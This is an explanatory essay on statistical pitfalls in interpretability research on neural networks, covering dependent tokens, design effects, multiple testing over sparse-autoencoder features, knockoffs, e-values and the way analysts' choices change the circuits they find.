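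The physicists' null hypothesis may be exactly true, but inside a language model a correlation of exactly zero is hard to believe. Suppose the strength of one SAE feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the strength of another 32 tokens later. That is enough for five sigma with 2,500 independent observations, but it might only mean that both features are commoner in texts about cooking. If the null hypothesis was almost certainly false to begin with, rejecting it mostly shows that the sample was large. (A fixed sigma level also means less as the sample grows, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.)

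A correlation can also be real and fairly large, yet have nothing to do with the proposed mechanism. A feature might seem to track a model's uncertainty only because both change with position in the response, and testing more tokens would lower the p-value further. Researchers usually control for position by adding it to a linear regression, but this removes only its linear effect, and position effects are often curved. If a rough control reduces the correlation by a third or a half, a better one might remove the rest. Matching is often safer. For example, to test whether tokens that share a feature influence each other unusually strongly, a researcher can compare each such pair with a random pair the same distance apart.

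Large samples are more useful when the claim specifies how big an effect should be. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tests claims of this kind with interchange interventions, a form of patching. In one experiment, a recurrent network reads a string of symbols and has to report its parity, or whether a count is odd or even. The researchers replace the values of some hidden units with their values from a second string, and count the intervention as a success if the network then reports the second string's parity. A typical claim is that patching some set of at most k units succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

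Taking the measured success rate at face value meant accepting 38 per cent of claims that were false by half a percentage point when there were 100 prompts, and 16 per cent when there were 2,000. Near a success rate of 90 per cent, the standard error is about 0.3/√n, where n is the number of independent prompts. For a single set of units chosen in advance, a difference of half a percentage point is therefore significant at the one-sided 0.05 level with about 9,700 prompts, and at five sigma with 90,000. The extra data help the researcher answer a question she cares about, because she has said what rate would count as success.

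### Tokens that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each observation is a fresh random draw. Quantum mechanics provides that randomness in a collider, but a network usually has none of its own. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* explains, fixing the input and the intervention also fixes the activations and the output, so chance enters only when the researcher samples inputs and interventions. If she patches the same head on the same sentence 22 times and the right name's lead shrinks the first time, it will shrink every time, and the coin-toss calculation will give five sigma from a single observation.

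Treating tokens from the same response as independent is a milder case of the same problem. Suppose a researcher measures one feature at 100,000 tokens and finds a correlation of 0.02 with whether the model's final answer was correct. If she treats the tokens as independent, the result is 0.02 × √100,000, or 6.3 sigma. But they aren't independent, because they come from 20 responses of 5,000 tokens each, and every token in a response has the same final answer.

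To correct for this she needs the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the feature's variance that comes from differences between responses. The design effect is the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an estimate. For responses of m tokens each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4,999 × 0.1, or about 501. The 100,000 tokens are worth only about 200 independent observations, and the result falls from 6.3 sigma to 0.02 × √200, which is about 0.3 sigma. Much weaker dependence would still matter:

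| Intraclass correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Significance of r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 6.3σ |
| 0.001 | 6 | 16,700 | 2.6σ |
| 0.01 | 51 | 1,960 | 0.9σ |
| 0.1 | 501 | 200 | 0.3σ |

Longer responses would barely help, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of responses divided by ρ, which here is 20/0.1, or 200. To reach five sigma with the same correlation and 5,000 tokens per response, the researcher would need about 6,260 responses. The formula holds only if one of the two measurements is constant within a response. If both varied from token to token, each with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the product of the two correlations, 0.01, would replace ρ. The design effect would then be about 51 and the result 0.9 sigma.

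A simpler method is to average the feature over each response and correlate the 20 averages with the 20 outcomes. In this example the correlation would rise to about 0.063, because averaging removes much of the token-to-token noise, but with only 20 observations it would again be 0.3 sigma from zero. Because the same underlying relationship produces different correlations in the two analyses, a correlation across tokens can't be compared directly with one across responses. The same is true of the accuracy of a probe that reads one token and the accuracy of a probe that reads a whole response.

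A permutation test on 20 responses cannot reach five sigma, however many tokens the responses contain. Suppose ten answers were right and ten wrong, and the feature's average was higher in every right answer than in any wrong one. The test measures how often shuffling the labels among the responses would produce a result at least this extreme. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of 20 responses as right, and only one gives that label to the ten with the highest averages, so the one-sided p-value is 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.4 sigma. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens instead would give a far smaller p-value, but it would wrongly treat tokens from the same response as independent.

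The true value of ρ depends on what the researcher measures, but activations can carry a great deal of information about which response they came from. In one test, a researcher gave 50 exam questions to R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and recorded the layer-10 vector at every token of its answers, collecting more than 10,000 vectors. On vectors not used in training, a linear classifier identified which of the 50 answers each came from with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The researcher suspected an error because the figure was so high, but another type of classifier still reached 65 per cent.

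Splitting tokens at random can ruin an ordinary probing experiment. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from a single token whether the model's final answer will be correct. If she divides the tokens at random between training and test sets, most of the test tokens will have close neighbours from the same response in the training set. The probe can then make correct predictions by identifying which response a token came from, without finding any general sign of correctness. Its accuracy would look excellent on 10,000 tokens but could fall to chance on a new question. To prevent this, she has to put all the tokens from a response in the same set.

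Pooling can also make a relationship look certain when its direction varies between responses. Suppose a relationship is positive in 11 of 20 responses and negative in the other nine, with 10,000 measurements per response. A fair coin gives 11 or more heads in 20 tosses 41 per cent of the time. Pooling the data is roughly like counting 110,000 measurements in favour and 90,000 against, which would be nearly 45 sigma if the measurements were independent. One group of researchers compared two measures of how sentences in a model's reasoning affect later sentences. They had up to 40,000 values per response, but calculated a separate correlation for each of their 20 responses and reported that 18 were positive. By the coin-toss calculation this gives p = 0.0002, or about 3.5 sigma. The pooled figure would have been more impressive, but this one is much better evidence that the relationship would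 appear in a new response.

The same reasoning applies when several responses answer one prompt, or when many prompts come from one template, like the sentences about Mary and John. A researcher who wants to generalise to new templates has to use the number of templates as the sample size.

### The nulls behind 10⁻⁴² and 10⁻⁷¹

To make a claim about networks in general, a researcher has to sample networks. Bugaud does this in a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate, which also produced some of the smallest p-values in the field. The procedure appears on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, apparently in a workshop paper, judging by the web address.

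The procedure has three stages. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers it before generating the test data. She then alters the networks' weights or holds activations at fixed values, runs controls, and checks whether larger changes have larger effects. Finally, she tests whether the claim holds in a new context without readjusting the method's settings.

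The example is a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time. In Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, the network's state h changes according to

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + u(x)),

where W is a matrix of weights and u(x) is a vector that depends on the current symbol x. The proposed mechanism involves "input-invariant dimensions", which are presumably entries of h that stay nearly the same whichever symbol comes next. This can happen because the tanh function flattens out for large inputs. If the input to tanh is around 3, changing it slightly changes the output by only about 1 per cent as much. An entry in this flat region can therefore store a fact, such as "the required pattern has already appeared", while the network reads any number of further symbols.

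In the first stage, the prediction achieved an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 newly trained networks, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen network with the predicted property above a randomly chosen one without it 97 per cent of the time. At the preregistered cut-off, precision was 97.8 per cent and recall was 92.0 per cent. If 100 of the networks had the property, the rule would find 92 of them and raise about two false alarms. The study also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses using thresholds set beforehand.

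In the second stage, surgery on the proposed mechanism caused a break in 393 of 393 cases, with p < 10⁻⁴². In the third stage, the claim transferred in 160 of 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale, with p < 10⁻⁷¹. Both success rates are 100 per cent, but the smaller sample has a p-value 29 orders of magnitude lower, so the two tests must have used different null hypotheses. Bugaud does not state them in the abstract, but readers can partly work them out.

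If the trials are independent and each would succeed with probability q under the null hypothesis, the probability that all n succeed is qⁿ. A fair coin, with q = 1/2, does not produce either of the reported figures:

| | Surgery | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 393 of 393 | 160 of 160 |
| Reported p-value | < 10⁻⁴² | < 10⁻⁷¹ |
| p-value if q = 1/2 | about 10⁻¹¹⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Value of q that gives the reported figure | 0.78 | 0.36 |
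| Trials needed for 5σ at that q | 62 | 15 |
| 95% lower limit on the true success rate | 99.2% | 98.1% |

On this reading, the null hypothesis assumed that surgery causes a break in 78 per cent of cases. If that was the rate for comparable surgery elsewhere in the network, most operations would have caused a break anyway, and the proposed mechanism would account for only the remaining 22 percentage points. But the test could instead have used q = 1/2 and counted the 393 breaks as about 140 independent cases, since the probability of getting 140 heads in 140 coin tosses is also just below 10⁻⁴². That would make sense if several breaks came from each network. It would also imply a much larger effect, from 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

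The label "beta-binomial" on the transfer figure refers to a model in which the success rate itself varies. Such variation makes an unbroken run of successes more likely, so the average success rate under the null must have been below 0.36 to give such a small p-value. If every success rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely under the null, the probability of 160 successes in 160 trials would be 1/161, or 0.006. The same data can therefore give a p-value of 0.006 or 10⁻⁷¹, depending on the assumed distribution of success rates, which readers can't determine from the p-value alone.

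The lower limits in the last row of the table are more informative and require no null hypothesis. Each is the lowest true success rate that would have a 5 per cent chance of producing a perfect record, provided the trials are independent. The larger sample gives the tighter limit, even though it has the larger p-value. After the first 62 surgeries or 15 transfers, further successes did not strengthen the case for a "five-sigma discovery", but they improved the estimate of how often the claim holds.

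A control group makes the null hypothesis much easier to interpret. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation*, which also concerns recurrent networks, reports a blind test in which a training recipe based on a mathematical analysis succeeded in all 20 runs and the baseline in none of 20. Under the natural null hypothesis that the recipe makes no difference, the chance of all 20 successes falling in the recipe group would be about one in 138 billion, or nearly seven sigma. The comparison needs only 40 runs, and readers can see both success rates.

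If the controls were sound, Bugaud's surgeries are strong evidence that the networks depend on the altered dimensions, but weaker evidence about what those dimensions do. Altering a dimension could cause a break whether it stores a fact or merely keeps the rest of the network stable. The blind prediction helps more with this question because the mechanism was used to predict in advance which networks would have the property. However, a rival explanation that picked out the same networks would have predicted the property equally well.

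The 300 networks support a conclusion about the population of Elman networks trained in a similar way. Such a sample is valuable because networks that behave alike can differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* includes 30 independently trained networks that all performed their task perfectly, but the number of units needed for the interchange intervention to succeed varied between networks. For a large language model, a researcher usually has only one trained copy and cannot afford to train 300 more. However many prompts she samples, her p-value applies only to that network on prompts like those.

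## Searching thousands of features for a significant one

A researcher who tests one attention head that she chose in advance does not need to correct its p-value for multiple testing. With an SAE, she is more likely to test every feature in the dictionary and report the ones that stand out. Suppose the dictionary has a million features, none of them is related to the behaviour, and the tests are independent. About 1,000 features will still have p-values below 0.001. At a five-sigma threshold, the expected number falls to 0.29, and the chance of at least one false discovery is roughly one in four.

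This is the look-elsewhere effect again, but features are easier to count than places on a histogram.

### Dividing the threshold by the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which counts a result as significant only if p ≤ α/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, at or below α. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and m chances of α/m add up to α.

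The five-sigma threshold, a one-sided p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, is equivalent to a 0.05 threshold with a Bonferroni correction for about 174,000 tests.

| Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold for α = 0.05 | In sigma | Expected false positives at p < 0.001 | Expected false positives at 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a few heads) | 0.005 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 144 (every head in GPT-2 small) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 | 0.14 | 0.00004 |
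| 32,768 (a modest SAE) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 | 33 | 0.009 |
| 174,000 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 174 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 | 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 10 million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 | 10,000 | 2.9 |

Five sigma is far too strict when a researcher tests only ten heads. In the earlier example, patching a head truly shrinks the right name's lead on 70 per cent of sentences. With 100 sentences, she will pass the corrected threshold of 0.005 about 92 per cent of the time, but she will pass five sigma only about one time in six. If she tests ten million features, five sigma is too lax, because she can expect about three false discoveries even if none of the features has a real effect.

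The geneticists' threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is also a Bonferroni correction. It is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in the human genome. All human geneticists search the same genome, so they can share one threshold, although some want to adjust it now that more studies include rarer variants. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the genome. They choose the size of their dictionary, so the same layer can have 16,000 candidate features or a million. They also need to correct for every layer and behaviour they searched, including any they don't report.

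A strict threshold can also exclude real effects. Many genetic associations that narrowly missed the threshold appear to be genuine. A researcher who wants a list of promising features for further study may prefer a looser threshold, even if it admits some false positives.

### Accepting a share of false discoveries

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual way to control it at a target rate q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at or below i × q/m. She then declares the first i results significant.

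Here is an invented example with ten features and q = 0.05:

| Rank i | p-value | Limit (i × 0.005) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.050 | No |

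Rank 5 is the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so the first five features are discoveries. That includes the third, even though it missed its own limit. Seven features would pass at 0.05 without correction, and only two would pass with Bonferroni.

If the researcher tests m features and accepts every p-value up to a cut-off t, she should expect at most about m × t false positives. If i features pass, the share that are false is about m × t/i. The procedure picks the most lenient cut-off for which this estimate is no more than q. Here, a cut-off of 0.024 yields five discoveries and an expected 0.24 false positives, an estimated false share of 4.8 per cent.

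Whether a cut-off of 0.001 is suitable for a million features depends on how many pass, because the expected number of false positives is about 1,000 in any case. If 1,100 features pass, nearly all of them are probably false positives. If 10,000 pass, about a tenth are, and Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.1 would give this same cut-off.

It also means that whether a feature passes depends on which other features are in the search. Suppose the researcher adds ten features that obviously respond to the behaviour, each with a p-value near zero. The original ten now occupy ranks 11 to 20 of 20, where the limits run from 0.0275 to 0.05. All seven features with p-values below 0.05 now pass. The overall false share is still under control, but the features that newly pass are the doubtful ones, and the ten added features were obvious without a test.

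Researchers already use the procedure on SAEs. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search through 16,384 features of a protein model for those that fire more often in one set of sequences than in another. After applying Benjamini–Hochberg, the researchers discarded features that fired mostly at the cut ends of the sequences, since these probably reflected how they had prepared the data. A multiple-testing correction could not have removed these features, because their association with the sequences was real. The researchers then ranked the remaining features by how strongly each favoured the first set and kept the top 30.

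### When features move together

SAE features are often correlated, for instance because the dictionary has split one concept into several entries. The Bonferroni correction remains valid however the tests depend on one another, but correlation makes it stricter than necessary. Suppose 1,000 features are really 100 groups of ten identical copies. There are only 100 distinct tests, so a threshold of 0.0005 would keep the chance of any false positive to the intended 5 per cent. Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.00005, which lowers that chance to about 0.5 per cent.

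Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR when the tests are independent and under some forms of dependence, mainly when the test statistics tend to rise and fall together. For other forms of dependence, a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,768. In the ten-feature example, only the two features that pass Bonferroni would pass this stricter version.

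Even when the FDR guarantee holds, correlation between features makes individual lists of significant features less reliable. In the extreme case, every feature is null and all are copies of one another, so they share a single p-value. With q = 0.05, the researcher finds nothing 95 per cent of the time and declares the entire dictionary significant the other 5 per cent, which gives an FDR of exactly 5 per cent.

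Resampling can improve on corrections that assume the worst-case dependence between tests, because it measures the actual dependence. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses SAE features to look for differences between groups of texts, such as survey answers from people who did and did not receive some information. The method can test about 10,000 concepts at once, even with only a few hundred answers, and limits the chance of k or more false positives, for a k the researcher chooses. It reweights whole answers at random, which preserves the correlations between concepts, so copies of one concept do not count as many separate tests.

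Researchers can also search one part of the data and test on another. If a researcher picks the best of 8,000 features on half her prompts and tests only that one on the other half, she has run a single test and needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the effect size, which the search inflates by favoring features that scored high partly by chance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 sequences three ways, to train the SAE, select features and evaluate them.

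Fresh data do not help if the score itself is flawed. In the same study, ranking features by how often they fired selected the ones that were always on. A second score measured how much more likely a token became when the feature fired. For a feature that caught every occurrence of a rare token, this score depended only on how rarely the feature fired, so the highest scores went to features that almost never fired.

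### Knockoffs as controls

A feature can correlate with a label without adding any information to the other features. A feature for "boring" might correlate with negative film reviews only because it tends to fire alongside a feature for "awful". In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès, Fan and colleagues developed a method for testing a stricter null hypothesis, that the feature provides no further information about the label once we know all the other features. Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE, apparently for the first time, in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025).

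The method, called Model-X knockoffs, gives each feature a synthetic control called a knockoff. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, so each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original. The researcher must also generate the knockoffs without looking at the labels, so that they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features provide.

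For normally distributed data, this is easy to arrange. With a single feature X of mean 0 and variance 1, the knockoff is

X̃ = (1 − s)X + √(2s − s²) × ε,

where ε is fresh normal noise. The knockoff also has variance 1, and its correlation with the original is 1 − s. A larger s makes the two easier to tell apart. With many features, the formula uses their full covariance matrix, and s cannot exceed twice that matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. In Enkhbayar's construction, one value of s applies to all the features. A few redundant ones therefore make every knockoff nearly identical to its original, and the method loses power.

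Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and an SAE with 32,768 features on the model's third layer. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 labelled examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. A penalised logistic regression then predicted the label from these features and their 512 knockoffs. Each feature's score W was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

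If a feature is null, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many null features have scores of t or higher. The procedure looks for the smallest t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because the method adds one to that count, divides by 129 and requires the result to be no more than q. Eleven such features give 12/129, or 9.3 per cent, while twelve would give just over 10 per cent. The method does not compute p-values for individual features.

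### What a 10 per cent rate promises

The method does not justify reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", as Enkhbayar says researchers can. The FDR is the average false share over many imagined repetitions of the study, each with new reviews and new knockoffs. The false share in this list could be 2 per cent or 40. An FDR of 10 per cent does imply that at least half the list will be false in no more than 20 per cent of repetitions, because otherwise the average would exceed 10 per cent, but some lists could still be mostly false. Elsewhere, Enkhbayar writes more accurately of *expecting* at most 10 per cent. The knockoffs are also random and the paper reports only one random seed, so repeating the analysis with other seeds would easily show which of the 129 features keep reappearing.

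For the guarantee to hold, Candès and colleagues require independent observations and a known joint distribution for the features. In exchange, they assume nothing about how the label depends on the features. Enkhbayar acknowledges these conditions in the abstract and describes the normal distribution there as a stand-in for the true one, but says in the list of contributions that the guarantee holds for any distribution.

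SAE features fit a normal distribution poorly because they are zero most of the time and, in most SAEs, never negative. The feature with the third-highest score fired on only 5 per cent of the reviews. A knockoff drawn from a normal distribution would be non-zero on nearly all of them, so it would not be interchangeable with the original, and the negative scores might no longer give a fair count of the false positives. Candès and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the method tolerates an estimated distribution. Simulated labels could test whether it tolerates one this inaccurate, since the researcher would know which features truly mattered.

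Some of Enkhbayar's other conclusions go beyond what the data support. One is that about 75 per cent of the 512 features carry no signal relevant to the task. A feature can miss the threshold and still have an effect, and one that shares its information with another feature may miss it for that reason alone. Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores, and considers a ratio of two or three meaningful. But Enkhbayar selected the features using those same scores, and selecting the top quarter of 512 scores drawn from normal noise would give a ratio of about two.

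Enkhbayar accepts that the method establishes only association. Here the association is with people's judgements of the reviews, not with anything Pythia-70M did, so a feature could pass the test even if the model never used it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the gap between a feature's association with an output and its effect on that output can be large. They selected features by an importance score with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and then altered them. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern was similar across four models. Predictions based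 on a feature's association with the output got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, partly because many of these predictions were zero, which they counted as wrong. Predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small internal changes, were right in 91 to 97 per cent. Correcting for multiple tests would not fix this, because the selected features may all be truly associated with the behaviour.

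### Searches that adapt as they go

Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and knockoffs all assume that the researcher fixes the amount of data in advance. In practice she may run a few hundred prompts, look at the results, drop the unpromising features and run more prompts on the rest. Every extra look raises the chance of a false positive, and if she keeps adding data and testing again, an ordinary p-value will eventually fall below any fixed threshold even if there is no effect.

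E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. If the null is true, the chance of a value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

E-values are easiest to understand as winnings. Suppose the null hypothesis is that patching a head is as likely to increase the right name's lead as to reduce it. A researcher starts with £1 and, at each new sentence, bets 40 per cent of her money at even odds that the lead will shrink. Her money is multiplied by 1.4 if she is right and by 0.6 if she is wrong. If the null is true, the game is fair and she can't expect to profit. If the lead shrinks in 15 of 20 sentences, she ends up with 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about £12. If it shrinks in 70 of 100, she ends up with about £3,700.

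By Ville's inequality, the probability that a player in a fair game *ever* multiplies her money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check her balance after every sentence and stop whenever she likes. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that p-values and e-values are both valid for a fixed sample size, but only e-values are automatically valid under optional stopping. However, e-values provide weaker evidence from the same data. For 15 shrinkages out of 20, the e-value of 12 is below the 20 needed to reject the null at 0.05, whereas the ordinary p-value is 0.021.

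Searching many components raises the bar from 20 to 20 times the number searched. If patching truly shrinks the lead on 70 per cent of sentences, the researcher's money grows by about 8.6 per cent per sentence in the typical case. She needs about 36 sentences to reach the bar for one head, 97 for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and 232 for ten million features. The number of sentences needed per feature grows very slowly as the search widens.

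Benjamini–Hochberg also has an e-value version. With m features, the researcher finds the largest i for which the i-th largest e-value is at least m/(i × q). This procedure controls the FDR under any form of dependence. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines it with ablation. Each feature accumulates its e-value from pairs of runs with and without the feature, so the test concerns what the network does when the feature is missing. Khera tried the method on a synthetic task, so it is still unclear how it performs on a large SAE.

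*Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses bets to construct intervals for quantities such as a circuit's average score. Each possible value has an imaginary player betting against it, and the interval contains every value whose player has not yet multiplied her money by 20. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that the intervals contain the true value at every look. Asiaee compared this method with a simpler one that also allows repeated looks but ignores how much the scores vary.

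One test used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. The score was the share of the correct name's lead that returned when a circuit's normal activations were patched into a run on an altered sentence. A circuit of 13 heads averaged 97.2 per cent. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the average was at least 90 per cent, and 357 to establish that it was at least 95 per cent. The simpler method needed 1,875 samples for the first claim and could not establish the second with 2,000. The three Name Mover Heads alone recovered 96.4 per cent, so a high score on this measure is not unique to the larger circuit.

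Another test measured how well a compressed network matched the original when the same internal swaps were made in both. The networks classified handwritten digits, and the compressed ones kept as few as 64 of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best compressed network with 256 units agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time, and 64 samples were enough to establish agreement of at least 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent, and none of the 12 compressed networks reached 90 per cent. Both results are statistically sound, but they measure agreement under different conditions, and only the researcher can decide which condition matters for her claim.

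Asiaee also tested the guarantee by checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Across 500 runs per setting, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed. A second form of adaptation, which steers later samples towards earlier failures and reweights them to correct for this, needed more samples than plain random sampling. It took a median of 118 samples rather than 88 to show that a poor match was below 70 per cent, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to show that a good match was above 90 per cent.

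For searches over many components, the paper recommends a Bonferroni correction for now and names e-value control of the FDR as the next step.

### A null that searches as widely

Corrections based on counting tests require a valid p-value or e-value for each test. When a researcher can't calculate one, she can repeat the entire search on data in which there is nothing to find, as physicists do with simulated backgrounds. For example, she can shuffle the labels among her prompts, search all the features again and record the best score. If she does this 999 times and the best shuffled score equals or exceeds her real best score nine times, the global p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This method accounts for correlations between features because the shuffled searches use the same features.

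A small pilot study from 2026 shows what can happen without such a check. Its authors posted it on a discussion forum, not in a journal, and it covers one language model with 1.5 billion parameters and six relations, such as a person's native language. The study is useful mainly because its authors retracted so much of it.

Researchers tried to extract facts from a model's activations with simple mathematical operations that turn, for example, the vector for a person into the vector for a language. They accepted a proposed fact only if a separate database supported it through at least two independent chains of other facts. For native languages, all 55 proposals that passed this check were correct.

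Then they tried proposing "French" for everybody. This constant guess passed the gate 63 times and was correct in 88.9 per cent of those cases, because it passed mostly for people with French connections. If the null hypothesis is a fair coin, 55 correct answers out of 55 is more than eight sigma. If each answer has an 88.9 per cent chance of being right anyway, the p-value is 0.0015, or about three sigma, and even that assumes the answers are independent. Once they included constant guesses, none of the six relations met the standards they had set in advance. A weaker result survived when they excluded the most common answers. They extracted 696 facts, compared with 32 when they paired the proposals with the wrong people. Of the 107 facts they could check in a sample of 400, 90.7 per cent were right.

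Two other apparent successes disappeared entirely. In the first, the authors trained an SAE with 24,576 features and found 41 that seemed to identify a type of entity, such as a person, with at least 90 per cent precision on new data. But 23 random directions passed the same test. No features passed a stricter test, which required, among other things, that each feature beat the best of 24,576 random directions. The authors attributed this to having only about eight usable activations per feature, so the result does not show that the SAE lacked such features.

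In one analysis, researchers searched about 396,000 directions in a model's weights for single neurons that produce particular programming idioms, and found convincing matches for all 13 idioms. As a control, they had tested 500 random directions and found no matches. But zero matches in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, and at that rate a search of 396,000 would produce about 2,400 matches by chance. When they searched as many random directions as real ones, the real neurons did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random directions.

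## How analysts' choices change the circuit they find

To find a circuit, a researcher has to choose the prompts, the intervention, the measure of success and the cut-off. Each choice has several defensible options, and the options she picks can change which circuit she finds. The analyses she could have run are harder to count than the features she tested in a dictionary, and formal corrections for multiple tests don't account for them unless she lists them.

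### From edge scores to a circuit

Automated searches treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately), and an edge carries one node's output to another. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

The search begins by scoring each edge. For one sentence, the score of edge e is

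S(e) = Y(patched) − Y(clean),

where Y measures the behaviour, for instance Mary's lead over John in logits. The patched run replaces the signal on e with its value from an altered sentence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost of exact scores at two forward passes per edge and sentence, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 sentences in GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore use an approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the signal by the gradient of Y with respect to that signal. This works well only if Y responds roughly in a straight line. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs.

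The researcher then averages the scores over her sentences and keeps the edges with the largest effects. To test this circuit, she replaces the signals on all the other edges and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Another popular method, ACDC, starts from the whole graph and removes each edge whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set amount.

With a cut-off, a small difference in scores can change which edges are included in the circuit. If one edge averages 0.101 and another 0.099, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps the first and drops the second, though averaging over a few different sentences might have reversed their order.

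### Thirty-two analyses of one experiment

Suppose a researcher sees two reasonable options for each of five choices:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One sentence template | Several templates |
| Altered input | Swap the two names | Use unrelated names |
| Replacement value | Average over many prompts | Value from the altered run |
| Metric | Lead of the right name in logits | Change in the whole output distribution |
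| Cut-off | Top 100 edges | Top 200 edges |

Five choices with two options each give an analyst 32 possible analyses, even before she picks a random seed for sampling prompts. If there were no effect and the 32 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. The true figure is lower because the analyses share a network and much of their data, but it is probably well above 5 per cent.

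When an analyst can choose among 32 analyses, the p-value of the one she reports is not adjusted for the other 31. This is a problem even if she ran only that one, provided she would have chosen another if the data had looked different.

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated the effect of four common freedoms researchers have, such as choosing between two outcome measures. Together, these raised the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to 61 per cent. They also used such freedoms with real data to reach the impossible conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

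A strict threshold would prevent most errors of this kind. At five sigma, the chance of a false positive anywhere in the 32 analyses is at most 32 × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about nine in a million. But the threshold guards only against chance results, and different analyses may measure different things. For example, replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average can both have real effects that pass five sigma, yet lead to different circuits.

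### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B. They used the name task, a subject–verb agreement task, and a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

Some of the variation was present before any search for a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was typically about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge's importance therefore depends heavily on the input, and the approximation adds more noise.

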